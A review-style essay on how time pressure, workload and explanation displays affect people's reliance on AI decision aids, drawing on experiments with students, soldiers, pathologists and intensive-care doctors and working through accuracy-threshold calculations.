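Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is a popular way to reduce overreliance, because it makes them think about the case before the aid can influence them. It has a drawback even without time pressure. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested withholding an AI's verdict on whether two photos showed the same person. In one experiment, people saw the verdict only if they asked for it, which they did for about a quarter of the pairs. In another, they gave a first answer and saw the verdict only if the AI disagreed. Neither method made people significantly more accurate overall than showing the verdict alongside the photos.

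With the second method, people accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw the verdict immediately. This seemed to reduce overreliance, but in another 1.9% of decisions their first answer happened to match the AI's mistake, so they saw no verdict and did not reconsider. Altogether, they agreed with the AI's mistakes slightly more often than when they saw the verdict immediately.

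The effect of a deadline also depends on which stage of the decision it shortens. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately limited the time people had to form a first answer and the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. People were more likely to stick to their own answers when they had less time to weigh the suggestion. The effect of limiting the time for the first answer depended on the task.

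Anchoring would predict both this result and the apparently opposite one from Swaroop and colleagues, because a deadline keeps people close to whichever came first, the advice or their own answer. The face matching participants had also answered before they saw the advice, yet they switched more often when they'd had less time to look. Their time was short only for the first answer, so that answer was weak and they had plenty of time to change it. Pathologists who made their own estimates also moved further towards an AI's under time pressure, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), so giving a first answer doesn't reliably stop people from relying more on advice when they are in a hurry.

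Forming a first answer also takes time that a person may not have. Claire Fu, writing for the University of Chicago, describes an experiment by Jiayin Zhi in which people wrote an argumentative essay from a set of documents, a task that usually took about 20 minutes. With only 10 minutes, people who could use a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late or not at all. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse ones. Writing an essay is very different from dispatching an ambulance, but the result suggests that thinking before using a model helps only if people have time to finish thinking.

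### Four seconds to decide on an attack

Time limits and advice may also change how people feel about a decision without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. Some cases were clear, while others required weighing a military advantage against a risk to civilians or infrastructure.

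Participants attacked in 96% of the cases that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not and 60% of the difficult ones. The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but they report no effect of the time limit or the AI on how often people attacked. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated themselves less responsible with the AI (69) than without it (75), and slightly less responsible with four seconds to decide (71) than with fifteen (73).

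The researchers interpret the lower ratings as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. The support is weak because they don't report how often the AI was right or how often people followed it. The overall attack rate can't substitute for these figures. If the AI's advice persuaded people to attack in ten cases and not to attack in ten others, the rate would stay the same even though twenty decisions had changed.

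### How accurate the aid has to be

A deadline that makes people accept more advice can help or harm them, depending partly on how accurate the aid is. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, and an operator with plenty of time rejects a share *c* of the wrong advice and a share *r* of the right advice. If a deadline makes the operator accept everything, they lose the mistakes they would have caught, *c* × (1 − *p*), and keep the right advice they would have thrown away, *r* × *p*. Accepting everything is therefore better when

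*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *r*)

Operators B and C from the earlier example both catch 60% of the wrong advice, but B rejects 5% of the right advice and C rejects 20%. The threshold is about 92% for B and 75% for C. The table shows how the number of right decisions per hundred changes for each operator if a deadline makes them accept all advice.

| Accuracy of the aid | Change for B | Change for C |
|---|---|---|
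| 60% | −21 | −12 |
| 80% | −8 | +4 |
| 95% | +2 | +16 |

This agrees with what Rice and colleagues found with reliable and unreliable aids. It also shows that the accuracy an aid needs before its advice is safe to accept in a hurry depends on how well the operator can tell good advice from bad.

People usually check advice less well under a deadline, which the comparison so far doesn't take into account. Suppose that B, when hurried, catches only 30% of the wrong advice and rejects 10% of the right advice. B's threshold then falls from 92% to 75%. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, a hurried B who keeps overriding it gets 78 of every hundred decisions right, two fewer than by accepting all the advice. B should override this aid when there is time to check its advice well, and otherwise accept what it recommends.

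The aid should therefore be compared with what the person can do in the time available. In the face matching task, the aid was far better than the participants at every time limit, so they should have accepted more of its answers. The luggage screeners with the 85% aid had almost nothing to gain from accepting more. In the alien task, people scored 0.51 on their own under time pressure and the aid scored 0.70, so relying on it heavily made sense. Relying on it completely would have lowered the average participant's score by 0.04 to 0.06, because they could still catch some of its mistakes.

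People in a hurry may also be worse at adjusting to how good an aid is. In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis, van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes, with AI advice that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. With enough time, people tended to resist the 60% accurate advice. Time pressure weakened this resistance but didn't make people rely more on the 80% accurate advice. If this holds more widely, deadlines make people more willing to accept advice from aids they should resist.

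An aid can be good on some cases and poor on others. For example, it might be right on 95% of routine calls and 60% of unusual ones, which make up a tenth of all calls. If a deadline made operator C accept all of its advice, C would make about 13 more right decisions per hundred calls overall, but 12 more wrong decisions per hundred unusual calls.

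## Laboratory experiments that vary both explanation and time pressure or workload

Swaroop and colleagues' alien experiment varied the deadline but not the explanation. Testing whether an explanation makes a deadline less harmful requires at least four conditions: a fuller and a thinner explanation, each with a longer and a shorter deadline. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run such a test in a series of experiments where people choose vehicles for missions.

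### The vehicle task

On each mission, a map shows a search area and two uninhabited vehicles, which may travel by air, on land or on water. The participant has to send the better one. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily outsiders could discover it, and lower scores are better. Weights, such as 80%, 10% and 10%, give the importance of each score. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's scores only if they lie on its route. An aid called the Recommender takes all this into account and proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The participant either accepts Plan A or picks the other vehicle, Plan B.

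The low-transparency display shows the importance the aid assigns to each score. The high-transparency display also marks which vehicle the aid rates better on each score and shows the aid's calculations in three bar graphs. Above each bar are symbols for all the conditions used in the calculation, each with the number it added or subtracted. In terms of the three-level model of transparency, the high-transparency display adds the reasons and the expected results.

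The aid's mistakes are therefore visible. If there is rain on a vehicle's route but no rain symbol above its travel-time bar, the aid has missed the rain. If the symbol has the wrong number next to it, the aid has miscalculated. But a mistake doesn't necessarily make the recommendation wrong. In a tenth of the missions where the aid recommends the right vehicle, it also makes a mistake too small to change the answer. For example, missing a fuel problem hardly matters if fuel has a weight of 10%. A participant may therefore see a mistake at a glance and still need several seconds to work out whether to reject the advice.

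### Twenty-five seconds or twelve

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher. They also caught fewer of the aid's mistakes, according to Salatino and colleagues. Higher transparency made people more accurate and raised their ratings of the aid's trustworthiness and usability, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter limit.

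This result is easier to interpret if we separate main effects from interactions. The main effect of transparency is its average effect across both time limits. An interaction means that the effect of transparency depends on the time limit. The table shows three possible patterns, using invented accuracy figures.

| If explanations... | Low transparency, 25 s | High transparency, 25 s | Low transparency, 12 s | High transparency, 12 s | Gain at 25 s | Gain at 12 s |
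|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| are useless in a hurry | 80% | 86% | 72% | 72% | 6 | 0 |
| help equally at both limits | 80% | 86% | 72% | 78% | 6 | 6 |
| solve the problem | 80% | 86% | 72% | 86% | 6 | 14 |

The interaction is the gain at 12 seconds minus the gain at 25 seconds, so it is −6, 0 and +8 points in the three rows. Tatasciore and Loft's result looks most like the middle row, where the two effects add up. People in a hurry benefit from the fuller display, but they still do worse than people who have the same display and more time.

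Failing to find an interaction is usually weak evidence that there is none, because interactions are harder to detect than main effects. In an experiment with four separate groups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. But if explanations were useless in a hurry, the interaction would also be twice as large as the main effect (6 points against an average gain of 3), so the experiment would be about as likely to detect one as the other. If the gain instead fell from 6 points at 25 seconds to 4 at 12 seconds, the main effect would be 5 points and the interaction only 2, which would be easy to miss. So for this task the result is good evidence against both extreme claims, but the fuller display may still help somewhat less when time is short.

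Testing only two time limits also provides little evidence about others. Five seconds might be too short to read the graphs at all, as in the earlier deadline example.

Extra workload seems to act much like a shorter deadline. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) report that transparency did not offset the harm in an earlier vehicle experiment where participants also had to do a second task without the aid's help.

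### More agreement with the aid

In these experiments, transparency improves decisions mostly by leading people to accept more correct advice. The clearest example is *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), in which 131 students each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission and an aid that was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, they accepted more of the correct advice and rejected about the same share of the wrong advice. They also decided faster, trusted the aid more and rated their workload lower. The high-transparency display contains more information, but its graphs spare users much of the arithmetic, which may explain the lower workload.

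The researchers also report a greater bias towards agreeing with the aid. This is not necessarily a bad result, because their index of bias rises whenever people accept more right advice and reject the same share of wrong advice. Suppose a display raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 88% and leaves rejection of wrong advice at 65%. Sensitivity, or d′, rises from about 1.2 to 1.6, and the bias towards agreement rises too, although people accept no more wrong advice than before.

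In other experiments, the extra agreement looks less harmless. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a more transparent display rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling it from right advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could give up some of their pay to check the advice with a calculator. They used the calculator less when the display was more transparent, and their decisions were no more accurate. The display may have made the calculator unnecessary, or it may have looked so thorough that people checked less. The unchanged accuracy fits either explanation.

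People may also read the display more carefully when they expect mistakes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* varied both the aid's reliability and its transparency. The fuller display helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but it did not help them reject wrong advice when the aid was more reliable. The researchers suspected that people weren't examining the display closely enough. If so, the display is least useful for catching mistakes when mistakes are rare and operators are least likely to look for them.

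*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which people with a more transparent aid accepted more of its correct proposals and rejected more of its wrong ones.

### Telling people how sure the aid is

In the experiment with 131 students, about half of the participants also saw a confidence label, which is much quicker to read than three graphs. The aid was either "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, which participants knew meant 90% or 60%. Overall, the labels had no effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, and they didn't change the effect of transparency.

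People did use the labels, though. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice, took longer and rated their workload higher. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not change significantly.

A shift like this could still have helped in principle. Take operator C from the earlier example, who catches 60% of wrong advice and rejects 20% of right advice. Suppose that half of the recommendations are 90% likely to be right and half are 60% likely. If C checks every recommendation, C makes 75 right decisions per hundred, the same as if C accepted them all. If C accepts every "highly confident" recommendation and checks only the others, C is right on 90% of the first half and 72% of the second, or 81 per hundred. C improves without getting better at checking, and saves time on half the cases. The students moved in this direction,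 but evidently not far enough to benefit.

The researchers suggest that labels might be more useful to people who have a second task and feel they have less time to check. That seems plausible, because people can use a label to decide which cases to check in the few seconds they have. But someone who always accepts "highly confident" advice will miss the error in the one case in ten where it is wrong.

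### Choosing when to see the explanation

People might read an explanation more closely when they have asked for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. Participants completed some missions with low transparency, some with high transparency, and some where they could choose the level. In the first experiment, they had a six-second preview of the mission and then up to 24 seconds to decide. In the second, they had up to 30 seconds to decide.

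Being able to choose the fuller display did not make people more accurate. They chose it on only 41% of missions, though there was no penalty for doing so, and 33 of the 161 participants never chose it. In the first experiment, they tended to ask for it on missions they had rated as harder (5.5 on a ten-point scale, against 3.9 for the others). They also rated their workload higher when they could choose. Deciding whether to look is a small task, so tools that show their details only after a click, like the Swedish dispatch aid, may add to workload.

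In these experiments, the fuller display didn't make people significantly better at telling right advice from wrong, even when they had to see it. In the first experiment, they accepted 92% of the right advice with the fuller display and 88% with the thinner one. They also rejected slightly less of the wrong advice with the fuller display, though that difference could be due to chance (p = .09 across the three conditions). With an aid that is right 80% of the time, accepting four percentage points more of the right advice adds 3.2 right decisions per hundred. Rejection of wrong advice would have to fall by 16 points to cancel that gain, or by only four points if the aid were right half the time.

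The researchers thought the preview, or the mixing of high- and low-transparency missions, might have hidden the benefit. They removed both in the second experiment and still found no gain in accuracy, though people with the fuller display decided faster across the whole study. When they combined their vehicle experiments to date, higher transparency increased accuracy and trust and reduced decision time and workload. The combined result is probably a better guide than either experiment alone, because a modest benefit can easily go undetected in one sample. But it comes from one task and one research group, so it doesn't show how well the benefit carries over to other work.

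Prompting people to look more carefully hasn't helped much either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants were told to take their time and check the display whenever their trust in the aid was inappropriate. The fuller display improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust, but the instruction did not improve accuracy or add to the display's benefit. Such an instruction would be even harder to follow with a 12-second limit.

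### Hotel reviews with a running clock

The vehicle experiments used one kind of explanation. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared two kinds under different types of pressure. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people paid to invent them. People working alone get this right only about 55% of the time. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's verdict and then answered again. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong.

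One group saw only the AI's verdict. For a second group, LIME, a common method, also highlighted the words that the AI associated with each answer. A third group read a short argument by ChatGPT for the AI's verdict, even when the verdict was wrong.

Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. In the baseline scheme, they earned 50 cents for a right answer. Under payment pressure, they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one. Under time pressure, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds, with a countdown timer on the screen. The table shows how each kind of pressure changed people's use of the advice compared with the baseline. "Right advice" means how often people corrected a wrong first answer after seeing a right verdict, and "wrong advice" means how often they kept a right first answer after seeing a wrong verdict.

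| Explanation | Payment pressure: right advice | Payment pressure: wrong advice | Time pressure: right advice | Time pressure: wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Worse | Little change | Worse |
| Highlighted words | Better | No change | Worse | Worse |
| Written argument | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The effect of explanation here depended on pressure. Without pressure, written arguments helped people both to accept right advice and to resist wrong advice, but pressure cancelled these benefits. Highlighted words made people less likely to accept right advice in the baseline scheme, and payment pressure partly reversed this. Many of these differences are small. The declines with written arguments under time pressure were statistically significant (p < .01 for each), though Haduong and Smith did not correct these p-values for multiple comparisons.

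The time limit was also generous. People took about 30 seconds per review without it, so most could have worked at their usual pace and still earned the bonus, and by a strict definition many were under no time pressure. The clock still seems to have made them rush, since they took about 20 seconds per review with it. This fits the idea that stress can narrow people's attention even when they have enough time, and it suggests that just displaying a countdown could make an explanation less useful.

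With either kind of explanation, people in a hurry were less likely to accept right advice and less likely to resist wrong advice, so on average they became worse at telling the two apart. Haduong and Smith think that rushed participants relied more on the AI. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". But if everyone had done this, they would have accepted more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

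Averaged over all conditions, people who saw written arguments were still more accurate than people who saw highlighted words or no explanation (p < .001 for each comparison). Perhaps ChatGPT's arguments were less convincing when its verdict was wrong. If they had been equally convincing for right and wrong verdicts, the extra persuasion would have done as much harm as good. Participants' trust in the AI did not reliably predict their accuracy.

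### Workload measured from brain activity

Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, tested explanations under different levels of workload but kept the time limits fixed. Their 34 participants identified objects in blurred and noisy images, choosing from four options. They had six seconds to give a first answer, then saw an AI's answer and had another six seconds to give a final one. The AI was right 80% of the time. In half of the trials, a heatmap on the image showed which areas had most influenced the AI's answer.

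Participants wore caps that recorded their brain activity while they worked on their first answers. The researchers calculated the ratio of the strength of a slow rhythm at the front of the head, which strengthens with mental effort, to that of a faster rhythm further back, which weakens with effort. An algorithm then sorted each person's images into low and high workload. For images the researchers had already classed as easy or hard, its sorting matched theirs 79% of the time.

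Overreliance was much greater under high workload, when the odds that people correctly resisted wrong advice were about a tenth of those under low workload. They did not accept significantly more right advice, so they weren't following the AI more in general. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on low-workload images, but less accurate than the AI alone on high-workload images.

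The heatmaps had no significant effect on accuracy or on either kind of reliance, at either level of workload. With 34 people, the experiment could have missed a real difference. For wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction between workload and heatmaps runs from an odds ratio of 0.16 to 1.37, so the data don't rule out a sizeable interaction.

"Workload" also has a narrow meaning in this experiment. It refers to the effort of recognising objects in difficult images, which the brain recordings picked up. A dispatcher with an easy case and five other callers waiting also has a high workload, but she may be able to spot bad advice if she gets a moment to look at it. People in this experiment might have over-relied on the AI more because they didn't know the answer than because they were busy.

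### Explanations that people can compare with the facts

Fok and Weld's argument about verification may explain why the vehicle display works better than highlighted words or heatmaps, since people can compare the graphs with the map. They can also check one condition without checking the others, so even a few seconds of checking may help.

Highlighted words offer no such comparison. In one of Haduong and Smith's examples, the method marked the word "is" as a sign that a review was genuine. People said they looked for features such as typing errors and excessive punctuation, so the highlighting often missed what they wanted to check. Heatmaps have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that the highlighted area often makes sense even when the AI's answer is wrong. For example, a heatmap may highlight the animal even though the AI has mistaken a cat for a dog.

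Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues provide some support for this account in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. They varied how much extra information people saw in the vehicle task and whether the aid also recommended a vehicle. They expected the information to be more useful without a recommendation, since people would then have to work out the answer themselves. People seemed to study the information more closely without a recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one. This result is consistent with the information being better for checking an answer than for finding one. The fuller information also raised trust overall, so trust was again a poor guide to where decisions had improved.

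Differences in training, feedback and the task itself may also explain the vehicle display's success. In the experiments on choosing transparency, participants watched a 25-minute presentation and completed 20 practice missions before using the aid, and they learned after every mission whether they and the aid had been right. Haduong and Smith's participants practised on two reviews and got no feedback after that. The vehicle task also has a right answer that anyone can calculate from the screen, whereas even a careful reader may be unable to prove that a hotel review is fake. Deciding which of two patients is deteriorating faster probably falls between these tasks, because the operator has some readings to compare but no formula that gives the answer.

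Researchers need to compare explanation formats within one task to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the task. The maze experiment did this without a deadline, and people benefited from a drawn path but not from written directions. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from an AI. They performed worse when the diagnosis was more uncertain, and more advanced explanations helped them most in those cases. In the biography experiment, by contrast, highlighted words helped less as cases became harder, so the depth of an explanation may matter as well as its layout. But a deeper explanation usually takes longer to read, and a crew fixing a fault may not have time for it.

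*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a simulator where the situation changes while people work. It measures performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference separately, so readers can check whether the explanation people like best is also the one that helps them most. Adding a time limit would test the layout account more directly. If that account is right, a shorter limit should reduce the benefit of a display like the vehicle graphs less than the benefit of an explanation people must read through before they can check anything.

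## Experiments with clinicians

Students and online workers usually learn the task on the day of the experiment, so an explanation may teach them something they need. Clinicians, who have years of training, might benefit less from an explanation because they can compare the advice with what they already know, or more because they can tell when the explanation makes no medical sense.

### An explanation with random values

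In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) gave 32 anaesthesia and intensive care doctors in Vienna the paper records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival in intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, estimated again, and then chose between an intensive care bed and palliative care. The doctors had four hours for all 59 patients.

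The doctors believed that two different AI systems were helping them, with one available for each patient, but both systems gave the same estimate for a given patient. One also displayed the factors that had supposedly influenced its estimate most, but the researchers had invented some of the factors and generated all the values at random. If the doctors had followed the explained advice more closely, they would have been responding to the appearance of an explanation, because it contained no real information.

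The doctors didn't follow the advice more closely when it came with an explanation. The median weight on advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it (p = .115). The researchers had planned for enough doctors to detect a difference of 0.2, so the explanation may have had a small effect but probably not a large one. The doctors ignored the advice completely in 30% of cases and typically moved halfway towards it in the rest. A doctor doesn't need reasons to split the difference, which may be why the explanation had no clear effect.

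The doctors' trust ratings suggested the opposite. When the researchers later asked the doctors how much they had trusted each system, the median rating was 7 out of 10 for the system with the random explanation and 4 for the one without (p = .007). A hospital choosing between the two on these ratings would have picked the system with the random explanation.

The ratings are weak evidence, though. The researchers asked for them in February 2023, eight to fourteen months after the sessions, and only doctors who remembered the systems could answer. At the end of their sessions, the doctors had rated their overall trust at 4, but those who remembered the systems later put it at 5.5. Their answers may partly reflect what they thought of explanations in general. Trust ratings from the day of the session were more informative, because doctors who reported more trust also gave the advice more weight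 (r = 0.56).

The time limit put only mild pressure on the doctors, though Laxar and colleagues describe the pressure as high but realistic. The doctors had four hours, or 244 seconds per patient, and the median doctor finished in 179 minutes, or about 182 seconds per patient. They sped up from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last, but they didn't give the advice more weight as they went along. The experiment doesn't show how they would use the advice if they had only thirty seconds per patient.

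The experiment also measured how far doctors moved their survival estimates towards the advice, without comparing those estimates with what happened to the patients. The typical move was only four percentage points, but that could matter for a borderline patient. According to the researchers' model, a doctor who put survival at 51% was about equally likely to choose intensive care or palliative care. At 55%, the chance of choosing intensive care was about 64%.

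### Doses for patients with sepsis

Researchers at Imperial College London studied advice on sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Doctors give these patients intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal. Nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient, so the researchers couldn't mark each prescription right or wrong.

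In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for 16 patients described on a computer. The doctors saw only the case for some patients, and for others they also saw their peers' prescriptions, an AI's suggested dose, or the AI's dose with a list of the factors that had most influenced it. Fluid doses prescribed after seeing the AI's dose differed from those prescribed from the case alone by an average of 90 ml per hour, or 85 ml per hour when the explanation was included. For vasopressors, the difference was the same with and without the explanation.

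The doctors averaged 79 seconds on a case with the AI's dose alone and 83 seconds when it came with an explanation. That difference could be due to chance, and four extra seconds is not long to read and weigh a list of factors, so some doctors may have barely looked at the explanations. Several said the factors didn't seem physiologically plausible. The researchers also suggest that the dose alone may already have persuaded every doctor open to persuasion. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

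In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) moved the task to a mock ward with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors examined six patients. For each patient, they chose doses, then saw an AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation and chose again. The AI recommended safe doses for four of the patients and extreme overdoses or underdoses for the other two, such as a big increase in vasopressors for someone whose blood pressure was already high.

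The researchers then asked whether the doctors would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice also includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, but the 29% for safe advice does not. Doctors had asked for help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of the requests counted in the 92% probably had little to do with the AI.

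Junior doctors relied more than seniors on having someone to ask. They wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. Juniors stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations on their own and seniors stopped 83%. Counting the recommendations they escalated, the figures rose to 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. If no senior colleague had been available, juniors would have lost more of their protection against unsafe recommendations than seniors would.

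In a yes-or-no task, someone who rejects 83% of wrong advice and 29% of right advice does worse than someone who accepts everything if the aid is right more than 74% of the time, by the formula used earlier for operators B and C. This comparison is too harsh on these doctors, because they can reject one safe dose and still prescribe another.

Doctors could still be influenced by a recommendation they stopped. On average, they changed their vasopressor doses by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned to give, and doctors moved a similar share of the distance towards safe and unsafe doses. Those who moved most towards unsafe doses tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have caught the problem in a real hospital.

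### What the doctors looked at

The researchers also tracked the doctors' eye movements and got usable results for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the times a doctor's gaze settled on each part of the room. The AI's screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself.

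The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers say they had too few doctors to detect one reliably, so doctors may have looked at the explanations a little more when the advice was unsafe. They didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often when the advice was unsafe.

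The doctors probably spotted the unsafe doses by comparing them with their own. Each doctor had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so an extreme recommendation would stand out even without an explanation. The researchers imposed no time pressure, and doctors spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient. In a real emergency, they might have to shorten the examination they relied on to choose their own dose.

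Doctors also tended to stick to their conclusions. After one of the unsafe recommendations, the "nurse" made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop it. Only two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping it to letting it through.

People may look more carefully if an explanation points to something they can check. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. An AI gave 18 correct and 6 incorrect recommendations. The main result, stated in the title, fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. However, the AI was wrong about the same six X-rays for everyone, so it's hard to separate people's response to wrong advice from their response to those particular images.

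### Ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images with an AI's estimate at least two weeks later. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI's estimate always came with an explanation, which showed typical examples of the cells the AI had detected and could mark each cell with a coloured dot. The experiment therefore tested the effect of time pressure only on advice that came with an explanation.

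When the experts worked alone, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points. The AI reduced their error by 1.8 points without the countdown and 3.1 with it, though the difference between these two reductions could easily be due to chance (p = .46).

Reliance increased under time pressure. The experts moved 48% of the way towards the AI's estimate without the countdown and 54% with it (p = .017). The researchers interpret this as stronger anchoring on the AI, but it could also be sensible. If the expert's errors and the AI's errors are independent and average out to zero, the combined estimate is most accurate when

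weight on advice = (expert's error)² ÷ [(expert's error)² + (AI's error)²]

where each error is the typical size of a miss. Suppose that 0.48 was the best weight without the countdown. The countdown made the experts' own errors 13% larger, so the square of their error grew by 27%. The best weight then rises to 0.54, which is what the experts gave it.

The match is this close partly by luck. The best weight depends on how accurate the AI was compared with each expert, and 0.48 might have been too high or too low to begin with. Still, the calculation shows that greater reliance under time pressure isn't necessarily a bias with estimates, just as it wasn't with the hurried operator B's yes-or-no decisions.

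The AI looks less helpful if we count correct decisions instead of measuring the size of errors. Laboratories need to know whether at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells, because below that level direct DNA sequencing may miss a mutation. In 67 of their 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in the other 38.

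Estimates can become more accurate while decisions get worse. Suppose 28% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An expert first says 40%, the AI says 8%, and the expert settles on the midpoint, 24%. The expert's error has fallen from 12 points to 4, but the estimate is now on the wrong side of the threshold.

The researchers report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is the 38 harmful switches as a share of all AI-assisted estimates. Those estimates include ones where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate isn't the share of wrong advice that experts accepted. Some of the switches might have happened without the AI, since people often give a slightly different answer when they see an image again. A control group that judged the images twice without help would have shown how often this happens.

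There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure didn't make them more common. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. That may be right, but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could well be due to chance.

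Confidence was a poor guide to any of these changes. Experts rated their confidence at 3.30 out of 5 when they worked alone and 3.64 with the AI, which matches the fall in their average error. But in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked separately at images that experts got wrong both alone and with the AI, in what is evidently the same set of data. Experts were most confident in these wrong answers when the AI had made a similar mistake. Their average confidence was 3.87 when the AI's estimate was close to their own and wrong in the same direction, and 3.24 when it was far from their own.

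The countdown increased reliance on the AI but barely affected confidence, which averaged 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, so a researcher who asked only about confidence would have missed the change. The average error with the AI rose by just half a point, though measuring only reliance might have led a researcher to expect much worse decisions.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists don't normally work to a ten-second timer. In practice, the time pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, so a pathologist can spend less time on easy specimens and more on difficult ones. The experts in the experiment couldn't use time saved on easy images for hard ones.

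### Wrong advice with reasons attached

Explanations of AI advice are supposed to help most when the advice is wrong. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone.

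A standard AI with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. A deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't significantly reduce the harm. If these effects stayed the same whatever the mix of good and bad advice, the harm would outweigh the benefit once more than about 28% of the advice was biased. The 4.4-point gain is for the prediction and explanation together, so it doesn't show how much the explanation contributed.

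Explanations did not help with drug choices either. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases, sometimes with a recommendation that five experts had rated as a poor choice. The researchers varied both the recommendation and the form of its explanation. Nagendran and colleagues, summarising what is probably this study, report that explanations did not protect clinicians from the bad recommendations.

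*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes several similar results. In one experiment, clinicians went along with the AI in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with explanations of increasing detail. More detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, but did not affect trust.

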